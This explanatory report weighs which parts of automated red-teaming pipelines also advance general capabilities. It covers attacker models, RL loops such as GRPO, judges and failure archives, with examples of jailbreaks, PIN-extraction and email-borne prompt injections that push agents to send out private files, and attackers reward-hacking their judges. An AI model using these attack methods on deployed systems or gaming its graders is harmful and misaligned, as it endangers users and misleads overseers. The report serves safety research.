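# Which parts of automated red-teaming systems also advance general AI capabilities

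## How an automated red-teaming pipeline works

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s for teams that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and computer security has its own version. In AI, the term has a looser meaning. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared six exercises, most of them by companies, and found no agreement on what red teaming covers or who should do it. The attackers were hand-picked experts, crowds of paid workers or event visitors, or language models. In automated red-teaming, AI systems search for inputs that make another AI system fail in ways its developer wants to prevent.

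An automated red-teaming pipeline finds a model's failures so that developers can fix them and make the next model safer. But some of its parts look much like those that laboratories use to make models better at coding or mathematics, so they might also make models more capable in general. A team that builds such a pipeline has to consider this when deciding which parts to develop further, fund or publish.

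One answer for the whole pipeline would be too crude, because the parts come apart. Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, rebuilt an earlier pipeline out of smaller public models and tried several targets and several classifiers in it. A team can likewise publish its judge and keep its attacker private. Five parts matter for the decision:

- The attacker is a language model that writes attempts to make the target model, the system under attack, fail.
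- The reinforcement-learning loop turns the results of those attempts into changes in the attacker, and sometimes in the target too.
- Diversity rewards give the attacker extra credit for attempts unlike its earlier ones.
- The judge is the classifier, prompted language model or small program that decides whether an attempt succeeded.
- The failure archive stores the attempts that worked, often with the target's replies and the judge's verdicts.

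The basic design comes from DeepMind's *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). An attacker language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a smaller classifier scored the answers for offensiveness. Earlier efforts had relied on people to write the test cases, which limited their number and variety. With a one-line prompt and no extra training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised the share above 40% but made the questions repetitive. In that run, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", for example asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

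### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Red-teamers of language models mostly look for two kinds of failure, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its developer has prohibited for every user, such as advice on committing a crime. A prompt injection uses text the model reads to override the instructions of its user or developer. In a direct injection, the user types this text to try to override the instructions of the company that set up the chatbot. In an indirect injection, an attacker puts the text in a web page, email or file that the model opens while working for someone else, so the attacker never has to interact with the model.

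Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different judges. For jailbreaks, one general classifier of harmful text covers many cases. An attacker can use an injection to cause any behaviour the user did not ask for, even a reply in the wrong language, so no single classifier is enough. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a language model to write a separate success criterion for each goal. Injections also matter more as models start to take actions. The target in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is an agent that clicks and types inside the user's own browser, so a successful attack can cause an unwanted action as well as bad text.

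In one harmless example, a company sets up a chatbot and puts a PIN in the system message, the block of instructions that outranks everything a user types, along with an order never to reveal it. A user then tries to get the PIN. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) presents a training dataset that includes tasks like this. Models are meant to give the system message the highest priority, followed by the application's developer, the user, and finally whatever comes back from tools such as a search engine. They should follow a lower-ranking instruction only where it is compatible with the higher ones. The user's request for the PIN conflicts with the system message, so the chatbot should refuse.

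### One attack from goal to archive

The pipeline starts from a goal, which here is to get the PIN into the target's reply. A training run needs thousands of goals, so Beutel and colleagues had a language model write them in bulk. Each goal paired an instruction for the attacker with a criterion for the judge. The team also converted an existing collection of requests by human red-teamers into the same format. For each task, Guo and colleagues prepared the system message with the PIN, an empty slot for the attack, and a short Python program to check the reply. A language model drafted all of this, along with a few sample replies that should pass the check and a few that should fail. The researchers discarded any task whose program misclassified a sample, then reviewed the rest by hand.

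Next the attacker writes an attempt. The attacker is usually a model without safety training, because a safety-trained model may refuse to attack anything. In the setup of Guo and colleagues, it reads the goal and the system message, including the PIN, but the attack succeeds only if the target reveals the PIN. The attacker proposes a message, a tool places it in the slot, runs the target and returns the result, and the attacker revises the message. This continues until the attacker stops or uses up a fixed budget of tries, and the last version becomes the attack.

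The target receives the system message and the attack together and generates an answer, which is all the pipeline needs from it. Perez and colleagues deliberately designed theirs to work without access to the target's internals, so an outsider can use much the same pipeline on somebody else's chatbot, as far as the provider's limits on use allow.

Then the judge scores the reply. For the PIN, a program looks for the digits. This score is a verifiable reward, meaning that a program computes it by checking the outcome, without using a model's judgment. A program can't check for offensiveness this way, so a trained classifier estimates it. For an unusual goal, a second language model answers a yes-or-no question about the reply. All three kinds of judge make mistakes. A program that looks for four digits in a row will miss a reply that spells them out in words, and Perez and colleagues warn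 that a flawed classifier can overlook whole types of failure. Once the attacker is trained on the judge's scores, it can also get a high score by finding weaknesses in the judge instead of the target. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Beutel and colleagues list it as an open problem for automated red-teaming.

The verdicts are also used to calculate the attack success rate, the figure that papers report most, which depends on how successes are counted. The 3.7% above is a share of individual questions. Other papers report the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. On the same data, that rate is higher, sometimes far higher, because a scenario counts as a success if just one of many attempts works.

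So far nothing has changed in any model. The change comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and score. In ordinary supervised training a model imitates fixed examples. In reinforcement learning it produces its own outputs, something scores them, and the training raises the odds of whatever scored well. Three terms recur:

- The policy is the model seen as a set of odds: given what it has read, how likely it is to write each possible continuation.
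- The reward is the number that an output earns.
- A policy update is a small change to the model's weights (the numerical settings that fix its behaviour) which makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward ones less so.

Suppose the attacker writes eight messages for the PIN task, and the judge gives a 1 to the one that works and a 0 to the other seven. The update makes the successful message, and messages like it, somewhat more probable. After many thousands of rounds, the attacker becomes good at extracting PINs, and perhaps at getting the target to break other instructions. Perez and colleagues write the objective as maximising E[r(x, y)], where x is the attacker's question, y is the target's reply, r is the judge's score for harmfulness, and E is the average over the questions the attacker tends to write. Only the choice of r makes this objective about safety. If r is instead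 a check that a computer program passes its tests, the same procedure trains a model to program better. This is the main reason people suspect that red-teaming pipelines advance capabilities.

The expression also has no term for variety. An attacker that has found one trick for extracting PINs can earn full reward by repeating it forever. Researchers call this mode collapse, and the "invisible" questions were an example. Perez and colleagues penalized the attacker for drifting too far from the starting model. Weakening that penalty produced more successful attacks but made them less varied. Diversity rewards address the problem directly by giving the attacker less reward for a message that resembles its earlier ones, even if the message extracts the PIN.

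Some pipelines train only the target. Guo and colleagues keep their attacker frozen, but its attacks still get harder over time because it tests each draft against the current, improved version of the target. In *GPT-Red*, by contrast, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's attacker and a group of targets against each other.

Finally, the pipeline archives the successful attack with the system message, the reply and the verdict. Developers use these records for training and testing. In training, the target faces the attack again several times, and the same Python program, with its scoring reversed, now rewards the target when the PIN stays secret. (Guo and colleagues skip the archive and pass each finished attack straight into the target's training.) In testing, developers use a fixed set of attacks to check whether the next model does better than the last. Training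 and test attacks should not overlap, since a model may do well on attacks it has trained on and still fail on new ones. Guo and colleagues build their test set from tasks that are never used in training, and Wallace and colleagues train on the weaker half of one set of attacks and test on the stronger half.

A model trained on PIN attacks can learn to simply refuse whenever a message mentions a PIN. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues mix in tasks where the system message states that the password is not confidential and a refusal counts as a failure. An archive can also lead to repairs without this kind of training. Perez and colleagues traced one offensive joke to the chatbot's training text, where it occurred 546 times, and suggested removing such passages before training later models.

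### Spillover, misuse and inflow

Discussions of whether a pipeline is "dual-use" tend to run together three things that call for different decisions.

Capability spillover is a gain in general capabilities (abilities useful across many tasks, such as reasoning, coding and following instructions) that results from work done for safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) warns that naive attempts to advance AI safety can backfire, and recommends work that improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. In the PIN example, spillover would mean that the trained target also got better at following ordinary instructions, or that another team used the training loop to build a model that is better at mathematics.

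Misuse risk is the chance that a component helps someone attack deployed systems. A file of working PIN attacks would probably not improve a model's mathematics, but it could be quite useful to someone trying to extract secrets from another company's chatbot. Perez and colleagues recognized from the start that an outside attacker needs only one success while the defender has to cover everything, and that attacks that work on one model often work on others. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists misuse among the limits of red teaming, because exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up bad actors, and recommends strict control over who sees the results. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company keeps that attacker separate from the models it deploys for the same reason. Outsiders therefore can't infer from this secrecy whether the attacker's training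 improved general capabilities.

The third thing is inflow, the use of capability methods and models in safety work. Perez and colleagues used a general-purpose language model as their attacker. Wallace and colleagues turned existing capability tasks into attack exercises by letting the attacker edit, for example, one email or web page that the target reads during a task. OpenAI reports that more capable models help to brainstorm goals, judge success and recognise variety, so a pipeline can improve just because its models do.

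Inflow differs from spillover in direction, though the two are easy to confuse because in both cases the safety team and the capability team have the same tools. If the red-teamers borrowed their training loop from colleagues who were already using it on coding tasks, running it on PIN attacks gives those colleagues nothing new. The loop can still become a source of spillover later if the safety team improves it. The capability team will want a way to run the loop at half the cost, or to keep it stable at ten times the scale, even if the improvement came from a search for leaked PINs. Whether a borrowed component produces spillover therefore depends on what the safety team added to it.

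## How to test whether a component is capability-neutral

A component is capability-neutral if building or publishing it does not appreciably raise general capabilities beyond what would have happened anyway. Nobody can check this directly, since that would mean comparing the world with one in which the component never existed. Four narrower questions are easier to answer:

1. Substitution: if an ordinary goal replaces the harmful one, which parts of the pipeline have to change?
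2. Measurement: does using the component raise a model's scores on general benchmarks?
3. Counterfactual: do capability teams already have the component, or something better?
4. Correlation: does success at the safety task simply track general ability?

The measurement test can detect spillover in the safety team's own model, but benchmarks run on that model can't show what another team could do with the training loop. Judging how likely spillover is elsewhere requires the substitution and counterfactual tests. The correlation test helps judge whether a better safety score is evidence of safety work at all.

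### Swapping the PIN for a maths problem

In the PIN example, the attacker wins when the target reveals the PIN. Suppose instead that the attacker wins when the target gives a wrong answer to a solvable maths problem.

The attacker now writes problems. It no longer has to get a chatbot to abandon its instructions, but it does have to identify which kinds of algebra or counting the target gets wrong. A model trained on PIN attacks would probably have to learn most of this from scratch, so the attacker's role transfers better than the trained model does.

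The judge becomes an answer checker, which compares the target's answer with the correct one instead of looking for the PIN's digits. Either program can be a few lines long. But the researchers knew the PIN because they had put it there, whereas someone now has to supply a correct answer to every problem. Each problem therefore has to be solvable, which also prevents the attacker from earning its reward by writing problems that have no answer.

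The archive becomes a set of hard examples. Its old records can't be reused for mathematics, but their format (task, reply, verdict) stays the same. The diversity reward can keep its formula but needs a new measure of similarity, because two maths problems can share nearly every word but require different methods.

The new goal changes only the reward r, so the loop stays the same. When developers then train the target, they reverse the scoring as before but reward the target for answering correctly rather than for keeping a secret, which means the pipeline is training a model to do mathematics.

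On this evidence, the loop is general-purpose and a file of PIN attacks is specific to safety. But the result depends on the substitute goal. If the system message told the chatbot to answer in French, and the attacker had to get an answer in English, that would also be an ordinary goal. Yet the attacker would need little retraining, the judge would need only a language check, and many of the archived attacks might work with small edits. It makes sense to try both a substitute far from the original goal, to see which parts would serve any purpose, and a close one, to see which general skill the safety task most resembles, which here is following instructions.

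Substitution can't show whether anyone would gain from reusing a component. A loop that works for any purpose may still be capability-neutral if every team that wants one already has one. A safety-specific dataset can also cause spillover without being reused, because a target that learns to follow its system message's instructions about PINs may get better at following the other instructions there.

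### Measuring a gain

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers measure both how much a method improves its safety goal and how much it improves something correlated with general ability. Their 2022 examples of the second measurement are Atari game scores and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. For a language model, benchmarks in mathematics, coding and instruction-following would serve the same purpose. If a new model is safer and no more capable than the old one, the balance between safety and capabilities has clearly improved. If it is both safer and more capable, they regard the effect on overall safety as unclear, because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but also do more damage. They call the unintended gain in capability a capabilities externality, which is close to what this report calls spillover.

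A before-and-after comparison needs a control. Suppose a target scores 60% on a maths benchmark before its PIN training and 62% afterwards. If a copy trained for just as long on ordinary conversations also reaches 62%, there is no evidence that the PIN tasks contributed to the gain. Safety scores also need a baseline. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted how well image models detect anomalies, meaning inputs unlike anything in their training, against how accurate the models are. More accurate models detected anomalies better even without any work aimed at improving detection, so a new method counts as safety progress only if a model using it detects anomalies better than a model of the same accuracy would by default.

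Deciding which model to measure is harder. Benchmarks on the PIN-trained target show how training changed that target, but not what a capability team could do with the same training loop. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring, more broadly, whether a method "can be used to increase general capabilities". To test this for a training loop, the safety team would have to run the loop on mathematics and see how well it works. That experiment is capability research, and a good result would be the spillover the team wanted to avoid. A more modest check is to record whether the safety team's changes made the loop more efficient or more stable on PIN tasks, and then ask whether there is any reason the improvement would not carry over to other tasks.

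### What capability teams already have

Because the definition includes the word "anyway", applying it requires estimating what would have happened by default. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the same standard to safety, arguing that research should improve it by more than it would have improved by default. They also consider the objection that safety researchers must advance AI reasoning to study the problems of future systems. They answer that general capabilities are not neglected, so safety researchers can let others advance them and use the results later.

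If many well-funded teams are already looking for a better training loop, a safety team has little reason to join them, but it also does less harm if it finds a small improvement by accident. How much less depends on who lacks the component and for how long. A public release may greatly help a university group that has no training loop, while adding nothing for a large laboratory that already has a better one in house. If someone else would have published the same improvement six months later, the spillover is six months of earlier use, which might be trivial for a judge program but matter more for a large saving in training cost.

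Companies hold most of the evidence about whether other teams already have a component or will soon build it. A safety team at a laboratory can ask its colleagues what they use, while an outside funder has to guess from what companies publish. Any team can also use this test to excuse a release. If ten teams each release something on the grounds that another team was about to, the field may move faster than any of them assumed.

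### The safety-capabilities questionnaire

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned their concerns into a questionnaire that researchers can attach to a paper. Six of its fifteen questions deal with the balance between safety and capabilities. Two of these call for a written answer:

- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- In what way does it hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks (those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential)?

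The other four are boxes to tick, and a tick counts as a warning:

- Does the work advance tasks that usually belong to capabilities research?
- Does it help research towards general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or carrying out clear instructions?
- In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the ability under study?
- Does the work advance safety along with, or as a result of, advancing other capabilities?

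No single answer settles the matter, as Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves point out.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a red-teaming benchmark, includes a fully completed questionnaire in its appendix. The benchmark consists of 510 harmful behaviours and a standard procedure for testing whether automated attacks can draw them out of a model. The paper compares 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences.

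Mazeika and colleagues argue that because the benchmark consists solely of harmful tasks, it should encourage tools that are especially good at making models robust to adversaries, rather than tools that raise general capabilities. In their second written answer, they conceded that automated red-teaming could make AI systems more reliable, which would strengthen the economic incentive to deploy them in more autonomous roles. They also conceded that the tools could search for failures on standard tasks instead of weaknesses in a model's defences, which is the same idea as the maths substitution. They judged that the contribution to preventing malicious use currently outweighs these concerns, and they ticked none of the four warning boxes.

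None of the four tests would detect an effect on deployment, so it is easy to overlook. A more reliable model may score the same on every benchmark and still be used to run more of the economy.

The blank boxes are harder to accept. One covers any work that helps research towards reasoning or helpfulness, which a tool that finds failures on standard tasks would do. Leaving it blank is reasonable if the answer concerns only the benchmark as released, with its harmful behaviours, but less so if it also covers the attack tools the benchmark is meant to encourage. Under the instructions, researchers also leave a box blank when it does not apply, so a reader can't tell whether a blank means a considered "no" or "not applicable".

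Self-assessment favours the author, and more than usual here, because Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the questions and also co-wrote HarmBench. The first question is how the work improves safety more than capabilities, which presupposes that it does. HarmBench concludes that the safety benefit outweighs the capability benefit without quantifying either. The sheet does mention one measurement, that training on attacks did not significantly reduce a model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, but it uses this to show that the model kept its capabilities, not to check whether it gained any.

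Assessing someone else's work does not entirely remove the problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for a well-known paper by other researchers, who had trained image classifiers on deliberately corrupted pictures. The method lowered accuracy on normal pictures, so it seemed capability-neutral. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged that related research had used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models, but they left the boxes blank because that improvement was a one-off with limited potential and was not part of the paper. Under that rule, a technique passes whenever its capability gains appear in someone else's paper. Decisions about whether to fund or publish a training loop should also take foreseeable follow-up work into account. It would also help to have the answer about a component's drawbacks written by someone from a capability team, who knows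 what they would do with it.

### Whether safety scores track general ability

The fourth question has had the most quantitative study. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. If they don't, a company can train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

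Their method has three steps. First, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores wouldn't count for more.

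Next they reduced the 12 scores to one using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. If PC₁ is the vector of those weights, the capabilities score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. Among the examples they list, it ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mixtral model.

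Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse order, and 0% means no relation. They arranged all safety scores so that higher means safer, so a positive correlation means that more capable models tended to score better on safety, and a negative one means that they tended to score worse. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low.

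The results for attacks on language models fall into two groups:

| Benchmark | Type of attack | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | +81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and other changes to standard language questions | +65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word changes | +45.8% |
| GCG | Suffixes that a search program adds to harmful requests | −28.4% |
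| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote and shared | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that an attacker model wrote and refined | −42.8% |

A high score on the older tests mostly reflects a model's general capability. The adversarial changes in AdvGLUE made little difference, since scores on the ordinary questions behind it already had a 61.7% correlation with capability. More capable models were not better at resisting jailbreaks and, if anything, resisted less. These figures are for chat models from mid-2024 and earlier, the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They are also rough, because with only 26 models, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −63% to +8% for the correlation between capability and resistance to human jailbreaks, so there may have been no relation.

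Later work supports the general warning more than the individual figures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tracked capability benchmarks more closely than they tracked one another. Refusal and over-refusal (turning down legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones) were exceptions, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. The study only partly replicates Ren and colleagues' work because it did not separate out a general-ability factor. It also found that a benchmark's scoring method predicted its similarity to other benchmarks better than the concept it is supposed to measure. Tests in which a language model grades free-form replies tended to rank models similarly, so two jailbreak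 benchmarks may agree partly because they use the same kind of judge.

It is not settled whether more capable models resist jailbreaks better or worse. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between jailbreak resistance and scores on two tests of knowledge, with a correlation of +0.08 (8% on the scale above) across 21 models. The correlation was +0.34 with 41 models, but the difference could be due to chance. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested over 600 pairings of attacker and target and found that more capable targets were generally harder to break. The results may disagree partly because the attacks differed. Ren and colleagues replayed ready-made attacks against every model, whereas Panfilov and colleagues used attackers that adapted to each target and became much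 less effective once the target was more capable than they were.

The evidence on agents, which use tools to act for a user, is also mixed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that several benchmark developers have early evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more on their own, though the survey did not verify their results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with more than 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Robustness in the competition depended more on a model's family and training method than on its capability, which suggests that developers can improve robustness without waiting for a more capable model.

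Whether a team finds a correlation can depend on how many models it tests and which metric it chooses. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a marked trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. They also used two metrics to score a test in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The test's correlation with a general knowledge benchmark was +0.71 when the score counted harmless and unsafe records equally, and +0.16 when it counted only the harmless ones.

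Even a solid correlation would not show that a tool causes capability gains, because it compares models from different companies, while spillover is the effect of adding a component. Companies tend to give a new model more computing power, better data and more safety training at the same time, so its safety and mathematics scores can rise together without either affecting the other. Nor would the lack of a correlation show that a tool is capability-neutral. Resistance to PIN attacks might be unrelated to mathematical ability across every model on the market, and the loop that trained it could still be excellent for teaching mathematics.

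Panfilov and colleagues found that a model's average success at jailbreaking other models had a correlation above 0.84 with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This correlation could hold even if training a model to attack doesn't improve its general capabilities. But a newer base model can raise the attack success rate by itself, so a team that wants to measure the effect of its own training has to compare attackers built on the same base model.

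## The reinforcement-learning loop and its environments

The reinforcement-learning loop is the part of a red-teaming pipeline that most resembles capability research, because only its reward is specific to attacks. The largest published example is the training of GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI described in July 2026. GPT-Red and the models it attacked trained against each other through self-play.

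### One round of GPT-Red's training

Suppose a user has asked an AI agent to summarise the unread messages in an inbox. The attacker may rewrite the body of one email, and its goal is to make the agent send a private file to an outside address. In the method of Wallace and colleagues, one round of training has seven steps:

1. The training program samples an environment, which consists of a conversation already under way, a set of files and one defender from a pool of models.
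2. It picks the place where the attack will go, here the email body, and gives the attacker its goal. The attacker also sees the user's latest request and usually the original email.
3. The attacker drafts an email, tries it on the defender and revises it, until it is satisfied or runs out of time. The program discards these trial runs and keeps only the final version.
4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
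5. The program puts the final email in place and resumes the defender from that point.
6. It computes a reward for the attacker and another for the defender.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In the trial runs in step 3, the attacker sees whether a draft worked, what the agent did, and feedback from judge models. Often it also gets the probability that the defender assigned to each piece of text. OpenAI's earlier browser attacker had a similar setup, in which it sent drafts to a simulator of the target and got back a full record of the simulated agent's reasoning and actions.

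The validity check in step 4 prevents a form of reward hacking. Someone who sends a malicious email can't change the agent's search tool or the user's settings files, so an attack that depends on such changes is weak evidence about real security. GPT-Red is allowed to edit only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. Ordinary programs and language models reject attacks that break the rules, such as edited tool responses that don't match the tool's normal format.

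In step 6, the defender usually has to do more than stop the attack to earn its reward. The attacker is rewarded if the private file is sent out. The defender has to ignore the planted instruction and also finish its assigned task, so keeping the file safe is not enough if it botches the summary. Part of the defender's training signal is therefore the ordinary reward for summarising email, which is relevant to the later discussion of spillover.

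Training both sides takes more compute than training the defender against a fixed attacker, but it seems to be worth it. Wallace and colleagues compared a self-play attacker with two frozen ones in a smaller experiment on Guo and colleagues' instruction-conflict tasks. Only one of the frozen attackers could try out its draft attacks. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest on held-out tests and ended up the most robust.

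### The group-relative update

Wallace and colleagues say only that "RL" updates the two models in step 7, without naming an algorithm. Many published red-teaming systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and the update compares them with one another. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, write the comparison as

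Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, μ is the average reward of the group, σ is the group's standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, Aᵢ, is the advantage of attempt i. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

With four attempts at the PIN task, and a reward of 1 for getting the PIN and 0 for failing, the formula gives these values:

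| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A success is reinforced more strongly when it is the only one in the group than when half the attempts succeed. When all four attempts fail or all four succeed, the advantages are all zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group, however much computing power the attempts used. GRPO therefore needs tasks that the model completes only some of the time.

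The update then adjusts the odds of each token (a word or part of a word) in each attempt. Let ρ be the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. For each token, the training maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A)

and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c. Bullwinkel and colleagues set c to 0.2, so once a token in a successful attempt has become 1.2 times as likely as before, making it likelier still brings no further gain. The limit stops one lucky attack from reshaping the attacker in a single update.

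An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it is simpler and needs less compute. Neither formula contains anything specific to attacks, and Bullwinkel and colleagues credit GRPO to *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning.

GRPO's faults also affect training outside red-teaming. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) points out that a common way of averaging over tokens gives less weight to those in long responses, which can bias training towards length. A team training a model to write proofs would have the same problem and could use the same fix.

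### What GPT-Red took from capability work

Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best frontier model at the time, so it could already reason, use a terminal and plan over many steps before any red-teaming began. When OpenAI wrote about the browser attacker in 2025, it gave the reason for training frontier models directly as red-teamers: every improvement in their reasoning and planning also improves the attacks.

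Most of the environments also came from capability work. They were the converted tasks described earlier, including some from the normal post-training datasets for GPT-5.6. (In post-training, developers teach a model that has already learned from a large body of text to be useful and safe.) The tasks cover web browsing, email and calendar services, calls to outside software, and coding. In some, the attacker has to put its attack into an image, such as a picture returned with search results. Converting existing tasks gave the red-teamers a wide range of realistic work without anyone having to invent it, and the range will grow as OpenAI adds tasks for training its products.

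GPT-Red also trained on ordinary environments with no attack in them. The team took these from OpenAI's standard post-training so that the model would stay good at following instructions, working interactively on code and being honest. The whole run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model in the GPT-5 series, though Wallace and colleagues give no figure in chips or hours.

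Smaller teams also borrow existing training loops. At NVIDIA, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small public model, using the GRPO implementation in VeRL, an open-source training library. They contributed the training prompts, scoring guides and reward. A larger language model turned each goal into varied instructions for the attacker and a scoring guide for the judge, which produced 36,220 training prompts. The reward had three levels: low if the program could not find an attack in the output, slightly higher for a well-formed attack that failed, and high for one that worked. With this off-the-shelf loop, the trained model attacked more successfully than the original Qwen3-8B, even on kinds of goals it had not seen in training.

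### Making joint training stable

Training an attacker and a defender together is harder than training one model, and a safety team might invent something generally useful while solving the added problems. Microsoft's AdvGRPO (Bullwinkel et al., June 2026) is a good test case because its stated purpose was to make GRPO work for joint training.

The problem it set out to solve had appeared in Meta's *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which trained an attacker and a defender at the same time in several ways. With GRPO, the defender's reward was erratic and declined on validation tasks. The paper's preferred method, based on direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from a judge's choice between two outputs and was much steadier. On HarmBench, attacks succeeded on 14.9% of prompts against the GRPO-trained defender and 4.7% against the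 DPO-trained one.

It isn't clear that GRPO itself caused the worse result. The GRPO version also replaced the judge's choice between two replies with a numerical score for each. When Paulus and colleagues made that change to the DPO version, its HarmBench figure rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. The DPO version also sampled its training outputs from a moving average of recent models, which smooths out sudden changes. Without that average, the figure rose to 19.9%. Either change alone raised the figure about as much as the switch to GRPO did. Paulus and colleagues say that better rewards or settings might improve GRPO's performance.

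AdvGRPO combines three remedies, the first of which deals with several rewards at once. Its attacker earns one reward when the target gives a harmful reply and another for the quality of its own message. The simplest approach adds the rewards and then applies the GRPO formula, but this loses information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two attempts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one attempt earns 0 in total and the other earns 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the other passes both checks and earns 2, the advantages are exactly the same. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is larger than the version in the table above.) GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding, so the attempt that passes both checks gets +1.41. A last normalisation across the whole batch keeps the advantages on a steady scale.

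The second remedy is to alternate training, so that the attacker trains for ten steps while the defender stays frozen, and then they swap. The third is to train the attacker alone first, against a fixed model. Without this step, Bullwinkel and colleagues found, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones. Nearly every attack then fails, and the groups of attempts look like the last row of the table and provide nothing to learn from.

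The evidence that these remedies cured an instability is weaker than the system's purpose suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed one remedy at a time, although for the second they shortened the turns to one step instead of abolishing them. They repeated the training with three random seeds, and every version trained stably. The defender's safety did change. The average share of WildJailbreak prompts on which attacks succeeded was 21.8% for the full method, 30.4% without GDPO and 32.1% without the head start. The last two figures varied by about 15 to 17 percentage points between seeds, so this difference is also uncertain. Perhaps any two of the remedies are enough for stable training, or perhaps the Meta setup had a problem that AdvGRPO did not have.

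As a safety method, AdvGRPO is competitive with earlier work but not clearly better. Its best defender started from the same public model as the one from Paulus and colleagues and matched its 4.7% on HarmBench, but did worse on WildJailbreak, at 21.2% against 8.5%.

Hardly any of the repair is specific to attacks. Liu and colleagues developed GDPO at NVIDIA and tested it on tool use, mathematics and coding. It raised accuracy on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, by up to 6.3% over GRPO. *Learning to Attack and Defend* appeared five months later and cites it, so the method moved from capability work into safety work. Other teams have since used it for ordinary purposes. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information and reasons about what it finds, and *APE* (2026) uses it to improve prompts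 for generating images.

Taking turns is also an old idea, and Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their setup to generative adversarial networks, a 2014 design in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes. The head start addresses a difficulty that also arises in maths training, where problems that are too hard or too easy produce no advantages. The contents of the rewards remain specific to red-teaming, such as a penalty when a reasoning model talks itself out of the attack.

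### Self-play for reasoning and coding

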